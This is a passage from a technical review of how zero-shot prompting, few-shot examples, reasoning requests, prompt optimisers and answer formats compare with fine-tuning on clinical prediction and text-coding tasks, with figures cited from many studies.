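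The same quirk could lower the score of a model that sensibly rules out readmission for patients who died. If it ranked the 17 patients last, its AUROC could not exceed 68%. In the preprint, DeepSeek R1 scored 58.2% for readmission, while Gemma 3 4B, with less than a hundredth as many weights, scored 85.2%. That gap is strange if the test measures medical judgement. This explanation is conjecture, but rerunning the test without the 17 patients would check it.

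Input length probably widened the gap in ClinicRealm. Zhu and colleagues gave the prompted models up to 16 times as much text as the fine-tuned ones. They applied the 512-token limit even to Clinical-Longformer, a BERT-style model that can take 4,096. Discharge summaries are often longer than 512 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the discharge plan. How much this lowered the fine-tuned models' scores is unknown. Input length does not explain the NYU result, because Jiang and colleagues repeated the zero-shot tests on full notes and found no significant change.

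Newer models explain at most part of the difference. On MIMIC readmissions, GPT-4o scored 75.9% and GPT-5 scored 86.3%, and Jiang and colleagues did not report testing GPT-5. But GPT-4o also did worse at NYU than on MIMIC, scoring no higher than 69.8% on any task. Neither group reported results for current models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so a hospital would have to test those itself.

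It is less clear how much the method of obtaining the probabilities matters. Zhu and colleagues asked for a step-by-step analysis of up to 500 words and then a number. Jiang and colleagues used the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options or, for GPT-4o, counted its choices over ten runs. If DeepSeek R1 had to pick an option immediately, it could not do the intermediate reasoning it was trained to do. The papers do not compare the two methods on the same model and notes, so any effect of the method is also conjecture.

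The difference between private and public records may also affect the comparison. Researchers have used MIMIC for years, so text derived from it may have entered the training data of general models, which would help zero-shot models on MIMIC but not on NYU's private notes. The patients also differ. Jiang and colleagues left out rehabilitation, dialysis and palliative care, where returns to hospital may be easier to predict. Separating these effects would require testing the same models with the same prompt on both collections.

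ClinicRealm's test sets are also small. Its one real prediction of death from notes was tested on 200 patients, 20 of whom died. By the standard formula, an AUROC of 88% on such a sample has a standard error of about five points. Zhu and colleagues call DeepSeek R1's 2.8-point lead over GatorTron significant, but it could easily be due to chance. The 11.6-point lead on readmission is less likely to be.

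A hospital with hundreds of thousands of labelled notes and the means to pretrain its own model can therefore reasonably expect fine-tuning to work better for predicting readmission. For a hospital with 8,000 notes and an old BERT model, ClinicRealm's results are more relevant, and it makes sense to start by testing a current model zero-shot.

### One model before and after fine-tuning

Neither study isolates the effect of fine-tuning on its strongest zero-shot model. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) come closer in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, where they test OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b before and after fine-tuning.

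The researchers took 702 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III and cut each record at a random moment before discharge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions from the notes before the cut, such as whether the patient would need dialysis during the stay, and labelled each one "yes" or "no" from the notes after it. This produced 6,400 training questions and 500 test questions, with different patients in each set. They then trained a LoRA adapter by reinforcement fine-tuning, with a reward that increased with the probability the model had given to what happened.

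| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, zero-shot | 69.9% | 0.199 | 0.127 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 79.9% | 0.145 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 79.5% | 0.146 | 0.042 |
| Always answering 24.8% | n/a | 0.200 | n/a |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b ranked patients better than chance, but its probabilities were no more useful than giving every patient a probability of 24.8%, the share of positive cases in the training set. Fine-tuning made its probabilities more useful than that baseline and raised AUROC by ten points.

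GPT-5 had almost the same scores without any tuning, and the remaining difference of 0.4 points is far too small to be meaningful on 500 questions. So in this test, fine-tuning on 6,400 labelled questions brought an open model level with a stronger general model, and a hospital that cannot send its notes to an outside provider might well pay for that. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its software for the training, so an independent replication would be useful.

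### Coding text by someone else's rules

Other tasks require the model to find or label things in a text as a particular group of human coders would, rather than forecast anything. The zero-shot models that researchers have tested have done badly on these tasks.

The largest of these comparisons used Spanish psychiatric notes from a hospital in Manizales, Colombia. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models which psychiatric concepts, such as hopelessness or delusions, each note mentioned. Two clinicians had annotated the notes. The researchers used 1,477 notes for training and 358 for testing, and reported results for 109 concepts.

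They measured performance with F1, which combines recall (sensitivity) with precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over the concepts, the models scored 0.20 to 0.60 zero-shot, 0.20 to 0.74 with up to five examples in the prompt, and 0.75 to 0.86 after fine-tuning with LoRA. Hand-written text patterns from earlier work at the hospital scored 0.85, beating every zero-shot model and roughly matching the best fine-tuned ones.

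The zero-shot models' errors were mostly false positives. Aya-8B caught 89% of the true mentions of a concept on average, but only 13% of its positive answers were correct. Mistral-small, the best zero-shot model, had an F1 of at least 0.8 on 25 concepts and 0.6 or less on 57. One would expect this pattern if the models could interpret the words but had not learned how these clinicians distinguished, for example, one kind of disordered thought from another.

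The tuned models also did fairly well on notes from a second Colombian hospital, where their F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16. But all the models date from early 2025 or before, because the researchers needed models they could run in the secure environment where they kept the notes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

Xi, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, did use what was then one of OpenAI's main models, GPT-4o. The task was to copy out every rare disease, other disease, sign and symptom in 208 test documents from a rare-disease organisation. These are the F1 scores for three of the four types:

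| Type | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, examples in prompt | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | BioClinicalBERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.837 | 0.704 |
| Other disease | 0.314 | 0.518 | 0.702 | 0.491 |
| Sign | 0.392 | 0.478 | 0.541 | 0.538 |

The zero-shot column favors GPT-4o because it reports the best of three prompts for each type, chosen by their scores on the test documents. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini still scored higher in every row, although it is a smaller and cheaper model. Symptoms were harder still for GPT-4o, which had a zero-shot F1 of 0.23, against 0.65 for BioClinicalBERT, a small model pretrained on biomedical text and clinical notes. The test set contained only 53 symptoms, so both figures are rough.

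The scoring accepted only exact matches, so if the annotators marked "severe joint pain" and the model returned "joint pain", the answer counted as wrong. The annotations followed conventions about where a phrase ends and about the difference between a sign, which a doctor can observe, and a symptom, which the patient reports. Stating conventions in the prompt raised F1 for rare diseases from 0.614 to 0.702 but lowered it for signs from 0.392 to 0.278. The fine-tuned model learned the conventions better from the 729 training documents than the prompted model did from written rules.

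Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had much less data in *Prompting is not enough*. They recorded 21 visits in which surgeons and the families of 19 children with scoliosis discussed an operation. Human coders marked 12 behaviours that make up shared decision-making, such as explaining risks or asking about the family's preferences. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

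Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.139 zero-shot. A simple classifier that used a small language model's numerical representations of the text scored 0.227, and combining the two gave 0.242. Agreement between two human coders was 0.695, though that figure is not strictly comparable. Labeled data helped, but both the classifier and the zero-shot model were far too unreliable to replace human coders.

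Modenesi and colleagues also found that test data can easily leak into training in a study with so few patients. Two children had two recordings each, so splitting the data by recording would have put the same child in both the training and test data. The researchers grouped the recordings by patient, but labelled examples from some test patients still reached the prompts whose outputs trained the combined model, so they excluded those results.

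The same pattern has appeared outside medicine. Bucher and Martini (2024), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that small fine-tuned models clearly outperformed zero-shot generative models at text classification. Their comparison predates reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether the gap has since closed.

### Structured records and very small datasets

ClinicRealm's finding that trained models lead on structured records has some support from newer work. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), researchers trained a language model on sequences of clinical events and then on outcomes such as death in intensive care. Among the training variants, the weakest used the internal representations of the unadapted language model as they were. (That is not the same as prompting a model zero-shot, but it does test what a model has learned without training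 on patient records.)

When the researchers replaced plain descriptions of events with bare codes, AUROC for predicting death in intensive care fell from 88.7% to 77.2%. Knowledge from ordinary text therefore helps with tables too, if the model also trains on patient records.

Conventional models have too little to learn from when there are only a few dozen patients. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested this on three datasets: deaths from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to lymph nodes, and subtypes of acute leukaemia. They put 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes into the prompt of GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, and trained conventional models on the same patients. Each test covered 400 other patients. The datasets came out after the language models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised the answers.

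On average, the language models did better with fewer than 50 training patients. With ten patients, their AUROC ranged from 78% to 94%. That advantage depended on the descriptions of the patients and the task, which is consistent with the models using medical knowledge from pretraining. Because the models were given few-shot prompts, these results do not show how they would have done with instructions alone. Bigan and Dufour work for TinyPred, a company with an interest in prediction from small samples.

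### General models against medical ones

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that fine-tuned clinical models with 345 million weights substantially outperformed every approach that relied on prompting a general model. By late 2023, however, Microsoft researchers had used elaborate prompts to get GPT-4, a general model, to beat Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2 on exam questions.

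Later comparisons mostly favour general models. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) found no clear advantage for biomedical models on medical data that was new to them. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), general models tended to beat medical models of similar size, especially at answering questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that frontier models also beat specialised clinical assistants.

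Most of these tests use questions with known answers, but the ClinicRealm preprint also tests models on predicting readmission. The general model Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.3% zero-shot, while HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model of the same size, scored 67.3%. Fine-tuning on the readmission labels raised the medical model's score to 77.8% and lowered the general model's to 75.8%. Medical training therefore helped only after the model was also fine-tuned on the readmission labels, and then only slightly.

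Specialisation can also bring technical limits. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on questions about patients' records. Llama 3.1 70B had an accuracy of 96.4% on the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% on the longest quarter. Llama-Poro-2-70B, a version adapted to Finnish, fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded the amount of text it could take in. Testing it only on short records would not have revealed this problem.

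### Where zero-shot use is enough

The table summarizes the evidence by type of task. "Enough" means as good as the fine-tuned models in the comparison, or close to them, which is a lower standard than being good enough to rely on in patient care.

| Task | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a patient's record | General models do well if the whole record fits in the input | 93.8% accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B on the longest Finnish records |
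| Classifying an outcome that the text already describes | Zero-shot is enough | Zhu and colleagues: 97.9%, against 91.5% for a fine-tuned BERT model |
| Predicting death in hospital from early notes | Zero-shot is about enough | Jiang and colleagues: 94.2% against 95.9%; Zhu and colleagues: 90.8% against 88.0% |
| Predicting readmission from discharge notes | Split | Fine-tuning wins at NYU, zero-shot on MIMIC |
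| Predicting other events during a stay | Split | Turtel and colleagues: fine-tuning added ten points to an open model and brought it level with zero-shot GPT-5 |
| Predicting length of stay or insurance denial | Labels win | Jiang and colleagues: Lang1 beat every zero-shot model |
| Predicting from structured records, thousands of patients | Labels win | Zhu and colleagues: 94.3% for death, against 81.3% for GPT-5 |
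| Predicting from structured records, fewer than 50 patients | Examples in the prompt beat conventional training; zero-shot untested | Bigan and Dufour: AUROC of 78% to 94% with ten patients |
| Extracting or coding text by local rules | Labels win, with no current frontier model tested | Frydman-Gani and colleagues: F1 of at most 0.60 zero-shot, 0.75 to 0.86 fine-tuned |

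## How instructions, examples and reasoning steps change the result

The zero-shot scores in these comparisons depend partly on prompts that the researchers wrote, and another prompt might have changed which model came out ahead. The hospital's own request has so far consisted of a question and a discharge note. A fuller version could read:

> You are an experienced hospital physician.
>
> Estimate the probability that this patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Count unplanned stays at any hospital. Do not count planned treatment, such as chemotherapy.
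>
> Example: 58-year-old man, two days in hospital for a skin infection, first admission in five years, walking and eating normally. Outcome: not readmitted.
>
> List the main risk factors, then give the probability.
>
> Discharge note: …

The prompt begins with a role, then defines the task and what counts as a readmission. The solved example that follows makes it a few-shot prompt. A request for reasoning comes next, followed by the note. The hospital could put the note first or add headings without changing the meaning.

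### Defining the task and the labels

A definition helps most when it gives the model a rule it could not have guessed, such as Zhu and colleagues' rule that a death within 30 days of discharge counts as a readmission.

Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, measured how much a definition in the prompt can improve results. They asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, whether each of 1,975 sentences from chest X-ray reports compared the current image with an earlier one. Their prompt contained three solved examples and a list of eight words that suggest a comparison, such as "stable", "still" and "new". F1 was 80.1% without the word list and 91.8% with it.

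The list probably helped by showing how the annotators classified borderline sentences. "Heart size is stable" implies an earlier image without mentioning one, so a reader could reasonably classify it either way. F1 did not rise steadily with the length of the list. It was 76.6% with four words, which was worse than with no list, and 89.4% with twelve. Wang and colleagues compared the lists on the same sentences they used for their final scores, so the 91.8% is probably a little too high.

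More detailed instructions can also make results worse. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons* (Jang, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), models had to identify the terms most important to the patient in 90 medical notes. Two physicians had already marked these terms. One prompt simply asked for key medical terms. A more structured prompt asked for diagnoses and then for the drugs linked to each, which was closer to the task as the dataset defined it. GPT-5.2's F1 score was 0.496 with the simple prompt and 0.336 with the structured one. Jang and colleagues suggest that the structure narrowed the models' output.

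The choice of prompt also reverses the comparison with fine-tuning. DeepSeek 8B, a small open model, scored 0.424 after fine-tuning on the physicians' labels, well above GPT-5.2 with the structured prompt and well below GPT-5.2 with the simple one. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have reported either result. Xi and colleagues also found mixed effects with GPT-4o, where written conventions helped with rare diseases and hurt with signs.

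Older models benefited from written rules too. In 2024, Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt on five clinical language tasks in *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*. With a prompt made of rules, such as that an abbreviation is typically capitalised, GPT-3.5 was 96% accurate at interpreting clinical abbreviations. That figure is rough because the test covered only 11 abbreviations from 55 notes.

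### Giving the model a role

Telling a model "You are an experienced hospital physician" can change the vocabulary and length of its reply and the considerations it mentions, but it adds no medical facts to the prompt. A role therefore probably matters more for open-ended answers that somebody grades than for questions with one correct answer.

The evidence that expert roles help is mixed even for open-ended answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four conditions on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles and six domains. Plain prompts did better on conceptual and explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology, which often needed a short explanation in ordinary language. Among the earlier studies the paper reviews, some found that roles improved reasoning or structure, while others found little or no consistent gain on factual tasks.

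A role can also act as an implicit instruction. If the hospital writes "You are a cautious physician", the model may give higher probabilities of readmission. Stating how to treat doubtful cases would be clearer. For predicting readmission, I would cut the role first, or at least test the prompt without it.

### Medprompt

In 2023, medical exam questions provided strong evidence that prompts affect results. MedQA has 1,273 four-option test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medical questions, scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 78.9% zero-shot and 81.4% with five fixed examples in the prompt. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) then reached 90.2% with GPT-4 in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, using Medprompt, a procedure that changes none of the model's weights.

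Medprompt starts by choosing examples to suit each question. Software converts every training question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for the new question and finds the five training questions with the closest embeddings. A question about rib pain in a runner might come with examples about muscles and joints, whereas a fixed set might be about rashes.

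Each example also includes reasoning that GPT-4 wrote itself. Before the test, Nori and colleagues had the model answer every training question and explain its steps, and they kept an explanation only if it ended in the correct answer. This filter is imperfect, since a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Still, with the same number of fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations and 83.8% with ones that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4's explanations were longer and more detailed, which may explain the higher score.

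Medprompt then asks the model the new question five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 had a slight tendency to favour options in certain positions. Shuffling changes which answer is in, say, third place, so choices based on position are spread over different answers. An answer that the model can work out from the question should still win the vote.

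Nori and colleagues added the steps one at a time to measure what each contributed. Written reasoning raised the MedQA score by 3.4 points, and the examples and the shuffled voting each raised it by 2.2 points. These figures are approximate because they depend on the order of the steps. Using 20 examples and 11 votes instead of five of each raised the score only slightly, to 90.6%.

Trying many prompts and keeping the best may produce one that works only on the test questions. Nori and colleagues therefore set aside a random 20% of each of their nine benchmark datasets until their method, Medprompt, was final. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the others, so they had not overfitted the prompt. This check cannot detect contamination, because GPT-4's training data might have included both the hidden and the visible questions.

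Medprompt also beat zero-shot prompting on exams in other fields, including law, accounting and nursing. The average gain was 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 on the medical datasets.

Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 started from different base models, so the result does not prove, as many readers thought it did, that prompting beats fine-tuning. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 scored almost the same, 82.0% and 81.8%. Medprompt also needs a stock of labelled questions, which makes it an elaborate few-shot method. Medprompt did show that GPT-4 could do much better on these exams than its zero-shot score had suggested.

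### Step-by-step requests and reasoning models

A user can ask a model to write out its reasoning without supplying any examples. Researchers introduced this technique, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, in 2022 with the sentence "Let's think step by step". It can help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps before the answer gives it more computation and lets it build on intermediate results.

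Asking a model to reason step by step does not always help. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgements about robots with people's. Given this request, GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave its score first and its reasons afterwards, when they could no longer affect the score. When told to give its reasons first, it did so, but its results were still 0.15 worse than with no request for reasoning. Intuitive judgements may not break down into steps the way a calculation does.

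Reasoning models changed the effect of prompting because they work through problems step by step without being told to. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (*From Medprompt to o1*, 2024) reran the medical exams with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

| Model and prompt | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 78.9% |
| GPT-4, five fixed examples | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 84.4% |
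| Med-PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 90.2% |
| o1-preview, zero-shot | 96.0% |

The table also shows that the usual account of Medprompt compares two versions of GPT-4. The 78.9% came from the first release and the 90.2% from GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. The three gains in the 2023 experiment add up to 7.8 points, but the full rise is 11.3, so part of the rise may be due to the newer model.

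On 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, o1-preview scored 98.2% zero-shot, while GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt and GPT-4o zero-shot each scored 92.7%. The exam took place after o1-preview's training data ended, so memorised questions probably do not explain its result.

Nori and colleagues also tested the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview, running each test three times. Adding five examples to the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, and across the other benchmarks examples were neutral or harmful on average. Describing the task in more detail helped slightly. Voting over several runs with shuffled answer options helped on every benchmark but multiplied the cost. For all 1,273 MedQA questions, GPT-4o with examples cost about $5 and reached 88%, GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 and reached 92%, and o1-preview with five votes cost about $500 and reached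 96%.

In one of their experiments, they gave o1-preview a prompt that described an emergency and demanded a quick answer, and another that told it to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt produced more hidden reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise with the amount of reasoning. Providers now offer an effort setting that lets a hospital get much the same effect by changing one field in the request.

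A broader test supports the idea that asking a reasoning model to work step by step adds little, though only one of its six models, OpenAI's o3 Mini, was a reasoning model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) ran the six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. It compared the standard zero-shot prompts of HELM, a framework with public leaderboards, with four alternatives.

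| Prompt | Average of the five other models | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 58.4% | 70.9% |
| Same instruction, different layout | 59.0% | 73.2% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Examples chosen by random search | 65.2% | 73.1% |
| Instruction and examples chosen by an optimiser | 64.8% | 73.1% |

Asking for reasoning raised the average of the five models other than o3 Mini by almost six points over the same layout without that request. It made no real difference for o3 Mini. Adding examples and optimised instructions then brought practically no further gain for o3 Mini or the other five.

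The difference is largest where the task involves arithmetic. MedCalc-Bench asks for a value, such as a risk score, calculated from a patient note. With HELM's standard prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o3 Mini 34.0%, which looks like a large gap in ability. With a request for reasoning, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.2%. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also reason before answering, but Aali and colleagues ran it without that mode.)

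A hospital that uses GPT-6.2 Astra or another reasoning model can leave out "think step by step" and choose a reasoning effort level instead. OpenAI already advised against the phrase when it released o1-preview. The phrase is still worth including with a small open model that the hospital runs itself, or when reasoning is switched off.

### When examples still help

Examples can still be useful despite the o1-preview result, which comes from exam questions where the form of a good answer is clear because it is one of four letters. Examples help more when the answer has to follow a form or convention that the prompt describes badly.

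For *IndoNutriQA*, Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026) collected 911 questions and answers on 120 Indonesian nutrition reports, with answers written by three nutritionists. They tested eight language models on 137 of the questions and used F1 to measure how many words each model's answer shared with the nutritionist's. Adding five examples to the prompt raised F1 for all eight models, by between 7.0 and 17.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 37.8% to 55.6%, and GPT-4o from 37.5% to 50.3%.

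Five examples are unlikely to have taught Llama much about nutrition. Fatyanosa and colleagues think they mainly showed it the style of the answers, and the rate of exact matches supports this. Llama's answer matched the nutritionist's word for word in 0.7% of cases without examples and in 16.8% with them. Word overlap does not measure whether, or how much, the answers improved for patients.

The best fine-tuned model in that study scored 36.3%, but this is weak evidence against fine-tuning. The model was small and could only copy a passage out of the report, and fewer than 9% of the nutritionists' answers appear there word for word. Fatyanosa and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the eight language models, so the study does not show whether tuning Llama on the 637 training pairs would have beaten prompting it with five examples.

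The medical-terms study by Jang and colleagues shows the same effect in a newer model, though it is easy to miss. They report no clear advantage for examples, and there was none under their lenient scoring rule, which accepts any answer that contains the physicians' term. Their strict rule requires the two phrases to share more than half of their combined words. If the physicians marked "heart failure" and the model returned "acute on chronic systolic heart failure", the answer would pass the lenient rule but fail the strict one, because only two of the six words match.

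With the simple prompt, adding two examples changed GPT-5-mini's score from 0.505 to 0.492 under the lenient rule and from 0.145 to 0.245 under the strict rule. The examples seem to have made its answers shorter without changing which terms it found. Under the strict rule, GPT-5.2 gained much less, from 0.310 to 0.326, and the fine-tuned DeepSeek 8B clearly beat it at 0.431. A patient reading a list of terms would hardly mind a longer phrase, but a program that looks up each term in a dictionary might fail to find it.

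More examples do not always improve results. In the X-ray study, Qwen2.5-32B had an F1 of 87.5% at spotting comparisons with no solved examples, 91.8% with three and 88.4% with five. Wang and colleagues also had the model label each finding as improved, unchanged or worse, and its F1 was 86.2% with no examples, 86.4% with two and 86.2% with four. Most people already understand "improved" and "worse" as the annotators did, and presumably the model does too, so the examples added little.

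The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.2, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. For the readmission question, I expect ten past notes with their outcomes would teach a model little about medicine. But choosing five notes with each outcome could distort the model's probabilities, as a balanced training set does.

### Order, layout and wording

Some changes to a prompt affect the score without adding any information. Aali and colleagues' second prompt kept HELM's instruction and changed only the layout around it. The average score across all models and benchmarks changed by less than one point. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40.4% to 55.8%, while GPT-4o fell from 45.5% to 41.7%. On school mathematics problems, o3 Mini gained five points and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost almost seven.

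With 446 questions, each GPQA score is uncertain by almost five points either way, so GPT-4o's drop could be due to chance. Llama's 15-point rise is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from scoring rather than better answers, because a new prompt layout can change how easily a script finds the final answer.

Earlier work found similar spreads. Nori and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions research in which changing only the prompt shifted a model's score on a school mathematics benchmark by more than ten points. Aali and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mizrahi and others, who found that paraphrasing an instruction can change models' scores and rankings. The order of solved examples also affects results, at least for older models. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, as with the two DeepSeek models in ClinicRealm.

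Public leaderboards usually report each model with one fixed prompt, so they have the same problem. When Aali and colleagues gave every model its best prompt of the five, the average score rose by six points and the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The gain ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, though choosing the best of five prompts inflates every model's score a little. Standard prompts therefore understated the performance of all six models, especially the weaker ones. All six date from 2025 or earlier, and it would be useful to repeat the test on current reasoning models, which may gain less from a better prompt.

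The easiest way for a hospital to guard against wording effects is to write the readmission question in four or five equivalent ways and run each version on the same notes. If the AUROC varies by only one point, the wording hardly matters, but if it varies by eight, a five-point difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

### Letting software write the prompt

Trying prompts by hand is slow, but software can do much of the work. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a framework that treats prompting as an optimisation problem. The user describes the inputs, the outputs and a scoring rule, and the software searches for a prompt. In one set of tests, accuracy rose from between 4% and 20% to between 49% and 88%, depending on the model. Such low starting scores suggest that the original prompts were poor, so the gains are a weaker guide to what a careful user would get.

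Most optimisers propose a prompt, score it on labelled cases and select the best. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a recent version in which a language model reads the errors and rewrites the prompt. Applied to 300 labelled discharge notes, it would go roughly like this:

1. Set aside 100 notes as a held-out set. Use 100 of the others for learning and 100 for selection.
2. Run the starting prompt on all the selection notes and record its score on each.
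3. Run the prompt on a few learning notes. Give a language model the prompt, the answers, the scores and an explanation of each error, and ask it for an improved prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few notes. If it does no better, discard it. If it does better, score it on all the selection notes and add it to the pool.
5. Choose a prompt from the pool and return to step 3 until the budget runs out. Then take the prompt with the best average on the selection notes and test it once on the held-out set.

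Always choosing the best prompt in step 5 can lead to a dead end, where small edits no longer help, so GEPA sometimes picks a prompt with a lower average. Suppose there are four selection notes. Prompt A is right on notes 1, 2 and 3, prompt B only on note 4, and prompt C on notes 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every note and better on one. A is among the best on three notes and B on one, so GEPA picks A three times out of four and B otherwise. Picking B is useful because it may contain a rule that A lacks, which the search can then build on.

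The resulting prompts can be much longer than the originals. In one test, the system had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. GEPA expanded a one-line prompt naming the inputs and output into about a page of advice, including a warning against merely rephrasing the question. Another instruction was that if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the query should target the region. A person would have had to study the failures to write that rule.

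Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, a prompt optimiser, with reinforcement fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B on six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from several documents. GEPA outperformed fine-tuning by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. A hospital that wants to use GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 cannot fine-tune either model, but it can optimise a prompt for both.

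Aali and colleagues report less encouraging results. In their tests, two other optimisers averaged 66.3%, against 66.2% for a simple request to reason step by step. They also tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Its average over the six models works out at 69.6%, compared with 65.2% for HELM's standard prompt and 72.3% for the step-by-step request. With a prompt from one optimiser, MIPROv2, Llama 3.3 70B scored eight points lower than with the standard prompt. MIPROv2 had only 35 questions on which to choose a prompt for that benchmark, far too few to tell whether a prompt was good or had scored well by chance.

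Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between tasks. An exam question already contains everything the model needs to know about the task, so a better instruction adds little. GEPA's search task had unwritten requirements that a program could discover from errors. Coding clinic visits by local habit is closer to the search task, and a clinician's note on why a label is right could serve as the explanation in step 3. Better instructions may help less with predicting readmission. An optimiser can discover that planned chemotherapy does not count as a readmission, but a page of instructions can hardly hold the many weak predictors that a model can learn by fine-tuning.

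An optimised prompt also makes the meaning of "zero-shot" less clear. The prompt may contain no solved examples even though its author used 200 labelled notes to write it. Anyone who reports the prompt's score should also report the number of labelled notes used, because a hospital without such notes could not have produced the same prompt.

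## How the answer is read out of the model

Even with a good prompt, the model's reply has to be converted into a spreadsheet entry, which for the readmission question is a "yes" or "no" and a probability. A short script usually does this, and its mistakes can't be told apart from the model's in the final score.

### Four answer formats

Free text is the least structured format. A model might describe the heart-failure patient's risk as "a little better than even". A person can easily understand this, but a script needs a way to extract the answer. Many researchers use a regular expression (regex), a pattern that finds phrases such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Others use a second language model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini with a regex as the fallback, and extracted a usable answer from 99.9% of 102,048 replies.

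Forced-choice answers are easier to read, because the prompt lists the options and the model must pick one, usually by letter. But the format also rules out conditional advice, such as telling a patient to go to hospital if the inhaler stops working, and the model has to pick a single level of urgency instead. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues found that three leading models got one asthma case right every time in free text, but at most 24% of the time when they had to answer with a letter.

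With structured output, the software enforces the format by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break the schema. This method is called constrained decoding. The result always has the right form, but as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) points out, a model that misunderstood the task will give a wrong answer in the correct format.

Enforcement can also lower accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of asking for JSON, a common structured format, from the effect of enforcing it. Asking made little difference in three open models, from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. But in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), enforcement changed the F1 of seven models by no more than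 0.014. Two reasoning models in that study improved a little when the researchers let them reason freely and enforced the format only on the final answer, though the models also got extra tokens. Because the effect varies so much between models, a hospital should run the same notes with and without the schema before relying on it.

The fourth format needs no written reply at all. In cloze scoring, the software gives the model the question and its options, then reads the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next token:

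> chosen option = the option i with the largest log P(option i | prompt)

Options can have several spellings. A script that checks only "yes" misses "Yes" and "YES", which are different tokens. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds up the variants of each answer and rescales the totals:

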